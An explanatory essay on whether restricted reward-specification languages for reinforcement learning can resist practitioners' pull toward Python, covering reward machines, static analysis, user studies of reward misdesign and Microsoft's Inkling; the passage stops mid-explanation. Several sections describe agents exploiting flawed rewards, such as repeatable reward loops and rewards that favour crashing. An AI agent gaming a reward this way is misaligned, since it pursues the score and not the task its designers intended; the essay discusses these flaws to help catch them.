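# Whether restricted reward languages can resist practitioner demand for general-purpose code

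## What is a restricted reward language, and what does the restriction buy?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment (a video game, a simulated robot, a conversation) and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to increase its expected total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. If it rewards the wrong behavior, the agent learns that behavior, sometimes very well.

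Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that agents have no inherent perception of reward, so a person must program the reward function even when the agent works in the physical world. Most people do this in Python, a general-purpose language in which a function can compute anything computable and call any library. The training software then treats the function as a black box that it can use only to get the reward for the current situation.

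A restricted reward language leaves out features such as unbounded loops and calls to arbitrary functions, so that a tool can establish facts about the reward by reading it before training starts. Programmers call this static analysis. A Java compiler does a simple form of it when it rejects a program that multiplies a number by a word. Restricted languages tend to gain a way to call Python as their users ask for more features. Whether that matters depends on how useful the restriction was, which is easiest to see by writing one reward with and without it.

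### One task, written twice

The stock example in this literature is an office drawn as a grid. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-by-9 version in which the agent observes its position and moves one square at a time. The agent earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and then reaching the office, and 0 for everything else. Position alone does not determine the reward. The reward function also needs a memory of whether the agent has been to the coffee machine.

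A reward machine provides one in the form of a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states and a rule for moving between them. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, define it as a tuple of six parts, (U, u0, F, P, δu, δr). For the coffee task they are:

- U, a finite set of states: u0 (no coffee yet), u1 (coffee in hand) and u2 (delivered).
- u0, the start state.
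- F, the terminal states, at which the task ends: here only u2.
- P, the predicates, which are named conditions that are true or false at each step: *coffee* (the agent is at the coffee machine) and *office* (the agent is in the office).
- δu, the transition function, which takes the current state and the set of predicates now true and returns the next state.
- δr, the reward function of the machine, which takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

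Two predicates can be true or false in four combinations, and two states need rules, so δu and δr have eight entries each. They compress to this:

| Current state | Predicates true now | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | *coffee* | u1 | 0 |
| u0 | anything else | u0 | 0 |
| u1 | *office* | u2 | 1 |
| u1 | anything else | u1 | 0 |

In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent starts at square (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and goes down twice to the office at (4, 4). The reward machine moves to state u1 on the first step, stays there for the next two, and gives a reward of 1 on the fourth.

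Here is the same reward in Python, for a map with those two locations:

```python
def reward(position, memory):      # memory starts as {"stage": 0}
    if memory["stage"] == 0 and position == (3, 6):
        memory["stage"] = 1
    elif memory["stage"] == 1 and position == (4, 4):
        memory["stage"] = 2
        return 1
    return 0
```

The two versions pay the same amount on every possible walk. The Python is shorter, and most programmers would find it easier to write.

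### What a tool can compute from the machine

Take the largest total reward that the specification can ever pay. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an algorithm for it that never touches the environment. It treats the machine as a small game in which the player chooses, at each step, which predicates come true. The value v of a state is then

v(u) = max over σ of [ δr(u, σ) + γ · v(δu(u, σ)) ],

where σ ranges over the combinations of predicates and γ, the discount, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Starting from zero everywhere, the algorithm applies the formula until the values stop changing. With γ = 0.9 the coffee machine gives v(u1) = 1 and v(u0) = 0.9. These are ceilings. On the walk above the reward arrives on the fourth step, so its discounted value from the start is 0.9³, or about 0.73, because a real agent has to cross the floor.

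Unreachable states are even easier to find, because a search that starts at u0 and follows every transition never visits them. The same kind of check catches bookkeeping errors. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write reward machines for a range of environments and printed the results. Their machine for Craftium, a Minecraft-like world, lists rewards for getting stone, iron and a diamond, but assigns all three to transitions from the start state that do not exist in the machine. As printed, it rewards only wood. The agents did learn the whole sequence, so the code that ran may well have differed from the listing, but a checker would have flagged the mismatch either way.

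A reward function can also contain loops that an agent can repeat to keep gaining reward. Zhou and Li (2022), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, describe the classic mistake in a task where the agent must carry a key to a door. If the reward for picking up the key is larger than the penalty for dropping it, the agent can gain reward by picking it up and dropping it over and over. Zhou and Li rule this out by requiring that the pick-up reward plus the (negative) drop reward not exceed zero. More generally, textbook graph algorithms can quickly check whether any cycle of transitions in a reward machine has a positive total reward.

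Two reward machines printed by Creus Castanver and colleagues show why loops are worth checking. In their key-and-door machine, gaining the key earns 0.2 and losing it deducts 0.2, so the loop nets zero. In their machine for Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, coming near the object earns 0.20, grasping it earns 0.40, and losing the grasp deducts 0.40 and sends the machine back to the start. No transition deducts the 0.20 for approaching, so the agent earns it again on every lap. If each transition took one step and the discount factor γ were 0.99, circling forever would be worth about 6.9, against 2.8 for going straight to the goal. In practice the arm takes longer to complete a lap, and if laps are long enough, discounting makes finishing worth more. Agents trained on this machine did better on most tasks than agents rewarded only for success, so the loop evidently did not ruin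 training. Still, the pipeline already included a second language model instructed to look for unreachable states and unintended loops, and a short program could have calculated the value of this loop exactly.

A checker can find a loop that yields reward each time it repeats, but it cannot determine whether the designer intended that loop. In one task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated running robot receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, so the loop is the intended behavior.

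That task also shows a second benefit, faster learning. Suppose the agent enters the office without coffee. A black-box reward function returns 0. Software with access to the machine can use the same step to calculate that the agent would have earned 1 in state u1, and can train on that as well. With this trick, the running robot averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training. Without it, the same learning algorithm ran for 30 million steps, more than three days of computing, and did no better than chance. On another task with the same robot, a single long run to a far point, the trick helped only a little and unreliably.

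The analysis above requires machines that emit numbers, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call *simple* reward machines. Their general definition lets each state emit an entire reward function over the raw states and actions of the environment. A general machine with one state can therefore express any reward that depends only on the current step, including one written in Python. The algorithm for the maximum works only on simple machines, so a specification can be a reward machine and still be impossible to analyze this way.

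### Why no tool can do this for all of Python

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text, so a tool can always check whether a program contains the word `while`.

The argument also applies to rewards. Suppose a tool could take any Python reward function and correctly determine whether it ever gives a nonzero reward. For any program A, one can write a reward function that runs A to the end and then returns 1. This function gives a reward if and only if A finishes, so the tool would reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every program. The same construction shows that no algorithm can always find the maximum total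 reward or detect loops that yield reward.

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that is right about *every* program, but many particular programs can still be analysed. For example, a decent analyser could notice that `stage` in the coffee function above only ever takes three values, and rebuild the reward machine from the code. When analysers for ordinary languages can't be sure, they answer "don't know" or overestimate what a program might do. A restricted language guarantees in advance that an analyser can give an answer for anything a user can write in it.

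The restriction makes some rewards impossible to write. A reward machine can store only as much as its fixed set of states allows, so it can reward the third coffee but cannot keep an unlimited count of visits. Researchers have gradually relaxed this limit. Alechina and Logan, in a set of course slides titled *Lecture 2*, list extensions that add a stack or counters to the machine, and note that two counters are enough to represent any problem a Turing machine can. Adding two counters therefore turns a fully analysable language into a general-purpose one, to which Rice's theorem again applies in full.

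### The code underneath

The coffee machine receives the truth values of *coffee* and *office* as inputs. A labelling function computes these values from the raw state of the simulator. Formally, it maps a step (the old state, the action and the new state) to the set of predicates that hold. In practice, it is ordinary code. According to Li and colleagues, nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods built on formal languages use labelling functions that people wrote by hand on top of the simulator.

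Creus Castanver and colleagues print their labelling functions, written in plain Python, next to the reward machines. One function checks whether a door is open by looping over every square of the grid looking for an open door. Another, `entered_goal_room`, returns true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns, and a comment calls this an example check. If the goal room were on the right, the machine would reward the agent for entering the wrong room, and no analysis of the machine alone would reveal the error.

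The calculation of the maximum considers every combination of predicates at every step, so its ceiling holds however inaccurate the labelling function is, provided that function doesn't crash or run forever. An error in detecting coffee cannot make the coffee reward machine give more than 1, but the analysis cannot establish that the agent receiving the 1 delivered coffee. The labelling function can also get around the restriction on counting. In the formal definition it takes one step at a time as input, but a Python version can keep a private count of visits and report a predicate such as *visited a thousand times*. The reward machine stays finite because the labelling function does the counting.

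Outside simulators, the labels become less reliable. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that perfect event detectors are unrealistic in many real problems, and Parac and colleagues criticise most later work on learning reward machines from experience for assuming them. Their own method uses noisy sensor readings to keep a running estimate of which predicates hold. Li and colleagues save labour by replacing the handwritten Python with a neural network classifier trained on labelled examples, but neither method makes the lower layer easier to check.

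### Other restricted languages, and three ways to keep them restricted

Reward machines are the main automaton-based family. Temporal logics express conditions over time as formulas, such as "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office". Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, notes that the most common temporal logic, linear temporal logic, can describe never-ending behaviour in ways a reward machine cannot. Goal-predicate languages, such as BDDL for simulated household chores, specify only the condition for a task to count as done. Declarative languages let the user describe the problem more broadly and leave the software to work out how to use the description. Inkling, a commercial language for industrial control, is one example.

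RLang is a research example of the declarative kind. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023) designed it to cover every part of a reinforcement learning problem, including how the environment behaves and hints about what to do. A goal takes one line (`Goal get_gold := gold >= 1`), and so does a penalty of 0.1 per step. The built-in operations are simple arithmetic, logic and sets. For anything harder, the user can write objects in a Python file and import them by name. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues give a fair reason for this, which is that when the agent sees only pixels, somebody has to supply an image classifier before a predicate can mean anything. The import feature is also an escape hatch, a feature that lets general-purpose code into a restricted specification. It meets the same need as the labelling function, and that need arises in some form in every language in these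 families.

Designers can keep such a language restricted in three broad ways. The first is to compile every specification to a finite automaton. Users can write in whatever notation they prefer, but the tool rejects anything it cannot translate. The second is to allow custom code only at extension points, which are declared places in the language that the tool can list and a reviewer can audit. The third is to set an expressiveness budget, a fixed cap on what a specification may contain, such as its operators, nesting depth or number of extension points. This differs from a limit on time or memory, because a one-second timeout still allows almost any reward that computes quickly.

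A restricted reward language *resists* the demand for general-purpose code if, after years of use, most users' rewards still lie inside the part that a tool can analyse. Forbidding such code in the manual is not enough, since a language with no users can do that. A language can meet this standard with an escape hatch that people seldom use, but it fails if every project begins by importing Python, even if its core is pure. The standard has to allow labelling functions written in general-purpose code, or no language would meet it. A reward therefore counts as inside when code supplies only the predicates, while the amounts and the order of events stay in the restricted language. If the imported code returns the reward itself, the reward counts as outside, because the restricted language is then only a wrapper around Python.

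## What do practitioners write reward functions in, and why?

Practitioners appear to write most reward functions in Python. No published survey seems to have counted reward functions by language, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence comes from the interfaces of the common training tools, because a reward must pass through one to reach the agent.

### What the training tools accept

Most reinforcement learning environments follow an interface that OpenAI popularised with its 2016 toolkit, Gym. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024), in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, list what a developer has to supply: definitions of what the agent can observe and what actions it can take, a `reset` function that puts the environment back at the start, and a `step` function. The `step` function takes an action, works out the new state, and returns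 an observation and a reward. In the coffee task, the code that moves the agent one square to the left would also calculate the reward for that move.

The reward function is often not written separately from the rest of the environment's code. Soemers and colleagues note that the environment's `step` method is usually a procedure whose outputs agree with some reward function that the programmer never states. Before a tool could analyse the reward, someone would have to separate it from the code that simulates the world.

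Soemers and colleagues name eleven alternatives to general-purpose code for describing whole environments, including the Planning Domain Definition Language for planning problems and the Video Game Description Language for simple video games. They observe that researchers use these less often as benchmarks than the Arcade Learning Environment (a set of Atari games) or the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies), neither of which is built on such a language. They give no figures, but they are arguing for description languages, so they have little reason to understate their use.

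Ludii, a language for board games, is one of the eleven and has drawn plenty of users. Its library has more than 1,400 game descriptions, some of them from designers with little or no programming experience. Those designers would otherwise have had to learn to program, which reinforcement learning researchers already know how to do. Researchers do accept restrictions when they get something in return. Soemers and colleagues describe a trend towards writing environments in JAX or CUDA, frameworks that run on graphics processors. Both restrict how people can program and require more skill, but the environments can run much faster.

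Software for training language models follows the same pattern as Gym. The agent's action is a piece of text, and the reward is a score for that text. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes a trainer in the open-source library TRL that accepts one or more entries under the name `reward_funcs`, each a Python function or a reward model (a neural network trained to score text). The trainer computes a weighted sum of their outputs. In OpenEnv, a toolkit for building training environments, the user writes a Python class with one method that takes an action and an observation and returns a number. Hugging Face's *Rubrics* calls this "the whole contract".

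Reward functions in verifiers, a library maintained by Prime Intellect, which runs a hub for sharing environments, are also written in Python. They can use anything from the model's output to the full state of the run. The library is actively maintained, and *verifiers 0.4.1* (Brown, 2026) came out on 3 November 2026. In ms-swift, a training library from the model-sharing platform ModelScope, users register their own rewards in a Python plug-in file. OpenAI's graders are a partial exception because users configure them from a menu of preset types.

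The examples in these manuals need few of Python's features. The one for OpenEnv gives a reward of 1 if a message is between 5 and 20 characters long, and the one for verifiers gives 1 if the model's response contains the correct answer. In Mintlify's *GRPO Trainer*, a copy of TRL's manual, a function gives 1 if the text matches a regular expression, itself a small restricted language for describing text patterns. Manuals use simple examples on purpose, so these are weak evidence about real projects, but they do suggest that people choose Python before they have a reward that needs it.

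Simple rewards can still be wrong. The verifiers example would give full marks to a response that lists every number from 1 to 100 when the answer is 42. A restricted language with a "contains" operator would allow the same mistake.

All this describes what the tools accept, which may differ from what people write. For example, these interfaces allow a Python function to run a reward machine internally. The studies that come closest to counting which languages practitioners use recorded other things. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function, but not which language they wrote it in. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), Masud, Wasi and colleagues sorted more than 50 papers by the source of the reward signal.

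If Python is the norm, there are three obvious explanations. Reward functions may have to do things that only general-purpose code can do, practitioners may work in a way that suits Python, or the restricted alternatives may be too hard to use.

### Do rewards need general-purpose code?

The strongest case that practitioners need general-purpose code comes from training models to write software. The papers from 2018 to 2025 that Masud and colleagues reviewed take their rewards from compilers, unit tests, test coverage, similarity to a reference solution, and learned judges. No restricted reward language will contain a compiler and a test runner, so practitioners have to call them from ordinary code.

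But calling a compiler is separate from deciding how much to reward a successful compilation. "The program compiles" and "all tests pass" are predicates, which the standard set out earlier allows code to supply. Many of the designs in the survey could be split this way. Posterior-GRPO, for example, rewards a model for good reasoning only if its program passes the tests. The tests and the judge of reasoning need code, but the rule connecting them is a single condition.

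Graded signals are more awkward. PPO-Coder, another method in the survey, adds a score for how closely a program's structure resembles that of a reference solution. Systems that summarize code often use BLEU, which measures word overlap. In these cases the outside code returns a number that goes straight into the reward, so it also supplies part of the amount.

A language could allow such numbers if it made the user declare their range. Suppose a reward is 1 for passing the tests plus 0.2 times a similarity score, and the language clips that score to between 0 and 1. The reward then lies between 0 and 1.2 whatever the similarity code does, and a tool can report this range before training. This guarantee is weaker than that of a reward machine for the coffee task with fixed rewards, because most of the range might never occur and the tool can't determine what the similarity score measures.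 The tool would still catch a term that can outweigh the tests.

The other common argument that practitioners need general-purpose code concerns dense rewards, which give graded feedback at most steps instead of only on success. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that practitioners use sparse rewards less because current algorithms struggle to learn from infrequent signals. For example, an agent rewarded only for parking a car correctly may never do so by chance, and would then have no reward to learn from.

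Self-driving research offers examples of dense rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They judged that at least 13 used reward shaping, meaning extra rewards that hint at how to do the task. Examples include rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, not changing lanes, and steering straight.

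Once somebody has measured the car's position and steering angle, each of these hints is a number multiplied by a weight, so none needs a loop or a library. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had started from a linear function, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. A language that allows only weighted sums could express a linear reward if underlying code supplied the measurements. Pure temporal logic could not express one without an extension, because its formulas are only true or false.

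Practitioners also make rewards dense when they don't need to. In an experiment by Booth and colleagues, 97 percent of the participants shaped the reward even though every available learning algorithm could learn from a sparse one.

Practitioners therefore do need general-purpose code, but mostly for measurement, such as running tests, reading from a simulator, or classifying images. These studies contain much less evidence that practitioners need it to turn measurements into rewards.

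### Does trial and error require Python?

The eight driving groups chose their weights by trial and error, not from a theory of good driving. They trained an agent, looked at how it drove, changed the weights or the attributes, and repeated this until they were satisfied. In Booth and colleagues' survey, 92 percent of the 24 practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

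This way of working can go on for a long time without exposing basic errors. Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Most people would prefer that the car stay parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the trip with the crash a higher total reward.

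They then asked how many crashes each reward function would tolerate before it favoured staying parked. Let G be the total reward for a trip and p the fraction of trips that succeed. The reward function is indifferent between driving and parking when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Muslimani and colleagues use an illustrative driving task with total rewards of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. The equation then gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 km and a crash ends it halfway, driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the car covers more than 55 km per crash. The car can therefore be rewarded for driving even when it crashes often enough that a human driver would lose their licence.

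Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine published reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where a real-world safety standard makes little sense.

These calculations require only the weights and a description of a few trips, without a training run. A tool could do them automatically for any reward made up of declared weights on declared measurements. Knox and colleagues had to do much of the work by correspondence, because only one of the ten papers they studied most closely fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a trip and the length of a time step.

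So trial and error produces bad rewards, and a restricted language could catch some of them. Booth and colleagues' experiment helps show whether trial and error also explains the preference for Python, because it took away Python's flexibility.

One study recruited 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, at four American research universities. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid called Hungry Thirsty. Food sits in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The aim is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, but could specify the reward only by setting four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or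 not.

That is a restricted reward language, and about as small as one can get. Participants tinkered with it regardless. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and all but two people tried more than one. The results were poor:

- 53 percent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, an agent that maximised the reward would not do the task as well as possible.
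- Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. They had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

The usual mistake was to rank the four situations by how good they seemed, without thinking about how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. An agent maximising this reward stays at the water and drinks forever. In the worst layout the food is nine steps away, and the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. On most trips the agent would collect penalties on the way and arrive thirsty and unable to eat, while staying at the water earns a steady 0.3.

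The analysis of reward machines described earlier would not catch this, because its imaginary player would choose to be neither hungry nor thirsty every time, for a reward of 1. The problem appears only when the analysis includes the distance between food and water. Booth and colleagues found the errors by computing the best behaviour in a full model of the grid, which is easy for a toy problem but usually impossible for a robot.

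Some of the trial and error may also be unavoidable, because a reward that suits one learning algorithm can fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 settings of the four numbers and ranked the settings by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the settings again. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. Analyzing the reward alone cannot predict such differences, so practitioners will keep running experiments whatever language they use.

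The experiment covers only one small task, and participants could change the weights but not invent new attributes. The driving groups did both. Changing a weight is equally easy in any notation. Adding an attribute, such as the distance to the nearest cyclist, takes one more line if the reward is Python inside the simulator. In a layered system, it means writing a new measurement in code, declaring it, and then using it in the restricted language. This gives Python a modest advantage that people who revise their rewards daily will notice. Prime Intellect's manual for verifiers lists adding reward functions among the common ways to revise an environment.

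Python tools also offer some help, mostly during training. GRPO, the training method behind the TRL trainer described above, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, by default, divides by the standard deviation. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group, and TRL reports how often this happens. With the default division, multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. The largest total reward a specification can give, which was informative for the coffee task, therefore matters less here than whether one part of the reward can far outweigh another.

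Practitioners can check a reward function before training even if it isn't written in a restricted language. Muslimani and colleagues devised a score that measures how well a reward function agrees with a person. The person ranks pairs of trips or behaviours, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by total reward. Ignoring ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. In a study with 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty, those with access to the score picked rewards that trained good agents 41 percent more often. The method needs only the totals, so it works just as well on a black box in Python. However, it doesn't cover trips that nobody ranked, while the analysis of a reward machine covers every possible sequence of predicates.

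### Are restricted notations too hard?

If people avoid restricted languages because they find them difficult, they should make more errors in those languages than in Python. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for reward functions. Existing studies test restricted notations alone or against each other, and their results depend heavily on the notation.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two ways for ordinary people to tell a robot what to do. To state a goal, participants listed facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the drop-off point". To state a reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking a given action while a given fact held. Neither involved programming. The main study had 30 participants, 21 of whom had never taken a course in artificial intelligence. Half watched videos of a robot, a block-stacking arm and a self-driving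 car, and wrote specifications that would produce the same behaviour. The other half read specifications and picked the video that matched.

The researchers expected goals to be easier, and 87 percent of the participants writing specifications agreed. These participants also rated the mental workload lower for goals than for rewards, and finished goals in a little over half the time rewards took. But their goals were no more accurate, and in the main study only 18 percent of the goals were correct, against 47 percent of the rewards.

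The most common error was including facts that were true only partway through the task. People who had watched a robot pick up a suitcase, carry it and put it down would list "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal, which made the goal impossible to reach. When Rani and colleagues added animations showing which facts had become false, five new participants got 73 percent of goals and 67 percent of rewards right. In a simpler version, 15 more people got 67 percent of each right. Reading was easier than writing, and participants read 93 percent of goals and 91 percent of rewards correctly.

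The samples were small and the tasks simple and predictable, and Rani and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Still, the findings show that people without AI expertise can use a restricted notation for rewards, at least when it is a table with a handful of rows. The participants who made the suitcase error were trying to describe a sequence in a notation that couldn't express one. A reward machine uses states to represent sequences, though Rani and colleagues didn't test one.

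Temporal logic has a much worse record. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed. The study tested how well two classes of students who had taken lectures on the logic, and a group of researchers who already knew it, could read and write short formulas. Most of the researchers worked at least partly in formal methods.

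| Group | People | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when reading formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". A formula without that operator applies only to the present moment. To keep an agent out of a wet corridor, someone has to write *always not wet*. If they write *not wet*, the agent satisfies the formula by starting on a dry square and can enter the corridor later. People also misread "until". In this logic, "red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 read at least one such formula as if green might never come on.

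Both errors are hard for a tool to catch because the formula is valid but means something other than what the designer intended. *Right or Wrong* (2024) studied formulas that novices submitted while learning to write software models. About 29 percent of submissions had syntax or type errors, which a checker can report at once. Formulas that were too permissive passed as valid, and their share rose from about 7 percent in the simpler logics to about 15 percent in temporal logic and in logic with quantifiers such as "for every". A reward formula that is too permissive rewards the agent for things the designer would not have accepted.

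Other people's specifications may be even harder to read when they describe a whole task. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, on signal temporal logic, a variant that handles continuous quantities and time intervals. Each participant saw 30 specifications for a robot playing capture the flag and had to say whether each was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win. The average score was 45 percent. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so the expected score for answering "valid" every time was 50 percent.

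Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were mostly right about the valid ones and mostly wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake for anyone reviewing a reward. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference, and familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers claiming that temporal logic specifications are easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

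Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, had 55 people try a similar task. Some had to draw routes that obeyed the specification before answering, which was meant to make them think through its consequences. Accuracy averaged 65 percent and did not differ significantly between those who drew routes and those who didn't. Accuracy in the earlier study was 45 percent, but participants in the follow-up chose between two answers instead of three, so guessing alone would have scored higher.

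Difficulty is a good reason to avoid writing rewards in raw temporal logic, but it doesn't adequately explain why Python dominates. The experts in Hungry Thirsty and the beginners with their score tables handled restricted notations without trouble and still specified the wrong thing. People may also misread Python rewards just as often. For example, a reader could easily assume that the faulty `entered_goal_room` function described earlier does what its name says.

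### Which demands could a restricted language meet?

Need is the best supported of the three explanations, but it explains only why practitioners use general-purpose code to measure what happened. Once they are writing Python for that, and the training tool expects a Python function that returns a number, it is easiest to set the rewards in the same function. Trial and error strengthens this habit because it favors whatever is quickest to edit, and temporal logic's poor record gives practitioners no reason to switch. This account fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly by asking practitioners why they chose their language.

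It also suggests that a restricted language could meet many of their demands without admitting general-purpose code above the level of measurement:

| What practitioners do | Example | What the language would need |
|---|---|---|
| Retune weights | The eight driving rewards | Named weights on declared measurements |
| Reward partial progress | Distance from the centre of the lane | Numbers with a declared range |
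| Pay for one thing only after another | Credit for reasoning once the tests pass | Conditions, or the states of a reward machine |
| Penalise long answers | TRL's gradual length penalty | A straight-line penalty between two limits |
| Check the format of an answer | TRL's pattern-matching reward | Regular expressions |
| Run tests, consult a judge, read pixels | Rewards for writing software | Code underneath, which supplies the measurement |

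Some of these reward functions, such as the length penalty, require little. According to TRL's manual, as reproduced by Mintlify, the user sets two numbers, such as a maximum of 100 tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) and a buffer of 20. Answers of up to 80 tokens then lose nothing, an answer of 90 loses 0.5, and anything over 100 loses 1. TRL implements the penalty in Python, but the user only supplies the two numbers, and a checker could immediately confirm that the penalty never exceeds 1.

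The last row of the table is a problem because a language that accepts a number from outside code cannot check whether that number is a measurement or a finished reward. A hurried user can compute the whole reward in Python, declare it as a single measurement called `score`, and give it a weight of 1. The specification would pass every check in the language, but all the decisions that matter would be in a Python file that the checker doesn't examine.

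## Does compiling every specification to an automaton keep general code out?

Compiling every specification to a finite automaton seems like a way to stop users from submitting a finished Python reward as if it were a measurement, because the compiler can reject anything it cannot translate. Microsoft tried the idea commercially with Bonsai, a cloud platform it ran until October 2023 for training controllers for industrial equipment. Customers described their tasks in a language called Inkling.

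Microsoft advertised the restriction as a benefit. "It constrains how you specify the problem," the company's Gurdeep Pall said of its approach in VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches Project Bonsai, an AI development platform for industrial systems*. Customers would state the outcome they wanted, and the platform would work out the reward function. Zhao and Campos (2021) describe how it did this in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*.

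### From a goal to an automaton

Inkling goals use five operators: *reach*, *drive*, *avoid*, *minimize* and *maximize*. Each takes a value to watch and a range for it. Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 1* uses two of them to train Moab, a small robot that tilts a round plate to keep a ball in the middle. With the constants filled in, the goal is:

```
avoid FallOff: Math.Hypot(State.ball_x, State.ball_y) in Goal.RangeAbove(0.09)
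drive Centre:  [State.ball_x, State.ball_y] in Goal.Sphere([0, 0], 0.02)
```

`Math.Hypot` turns the two coordinates into a distance from the centre. The plate has a radius of 0.1125 m, and the region to avoid starts at 80 percent of that, or 0.09 m. The target circle has a radius of 0.02 m, the value in Microsoft's sample files.

The compiler first translates each line into Extended Truncated Linear Temporal Logic (ETLTL). Its basic statements have the form f(s) < c, where s is the state of the simulator, f is a function that maps s to one number, and c is a constant. The operator F means "at some point from now on", and Gₖ means "at each of the next k steps", where k is usually the number of steps left in the episode (one full run of the task).

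| Operator | What it tells the agent | ETLTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| reach | Get into the range as quickly as possible | F(in range) |
| drive | Get into the range quickly and stay there | Gₖ(F(in range)) |
| avoid | Stay out of the range | Gₖ(not in range) |
| minimize | Push the value as low as possible | Gₖ(F(below the bound)) |
| maximize | Push the value as high as possible | Gₖ(F(above the bound)) |

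Some of these formulas are weaker than the descriptions beside them. In a finite episode, the formula for *drive* only requires the ball to be in the target at the end. If the ball rolls around the plate for 249 steps and enters the target on step 250, the last, the formula holds because at every step the ball was in the target or would be later. The pressure to get there quickly and stay comes from numbers that the software adds later, so a tool that checked only the formula would miss it.

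The next stage turns the formula into an automaton. Zhao and Campos started from an existing design for robot arms, in which the episode ends as soon as the robot completes its task. That doesn't suit a factory that should keep cutting costs even after they fall below some limit. Their version, the semi-finite state predicate automaton, lets the agent stay in an acceptance state (where the goal counts as met) and keep earning reward until time runs out. They prove that every ETLTL formula has such an automaton.

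Three states are enough for the ball. It is *rolling* when it is on the safe part of the plate but outside the target, *centred* when it is in the target, and *lost* when it is more than 0.09 m from the centre. *Centred* is the acceptance state, and the ball can move between *rolling* and *centred* any number of times. *Lost* is a trap state, which the ball cannot leave.

This automaton stores very little information. The coffee machine described earlier used its states to record that coffee came before the office. ETLTL can express that order too, as F(coffee and X(F(office))), where X means "from the next step". But Inkling users could not write it, because in 2021 the operators *then*, *until*, *and* and *or* were still on Microsoft's list for future versions, although Zhao and Campos had already worked out their translations. A customer who needed one thing to happen before another had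 to make the simulator track the order or write the reward by hand.

### One step of the ball

To get a reward from the automaton, the software measures how far each condition is from switching between true and false. This number, called robustness, is positive when the condition holds and negative when it doesn't. For the condition x < c, robustness is c − x. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two numbers, and "or" takes the larger.

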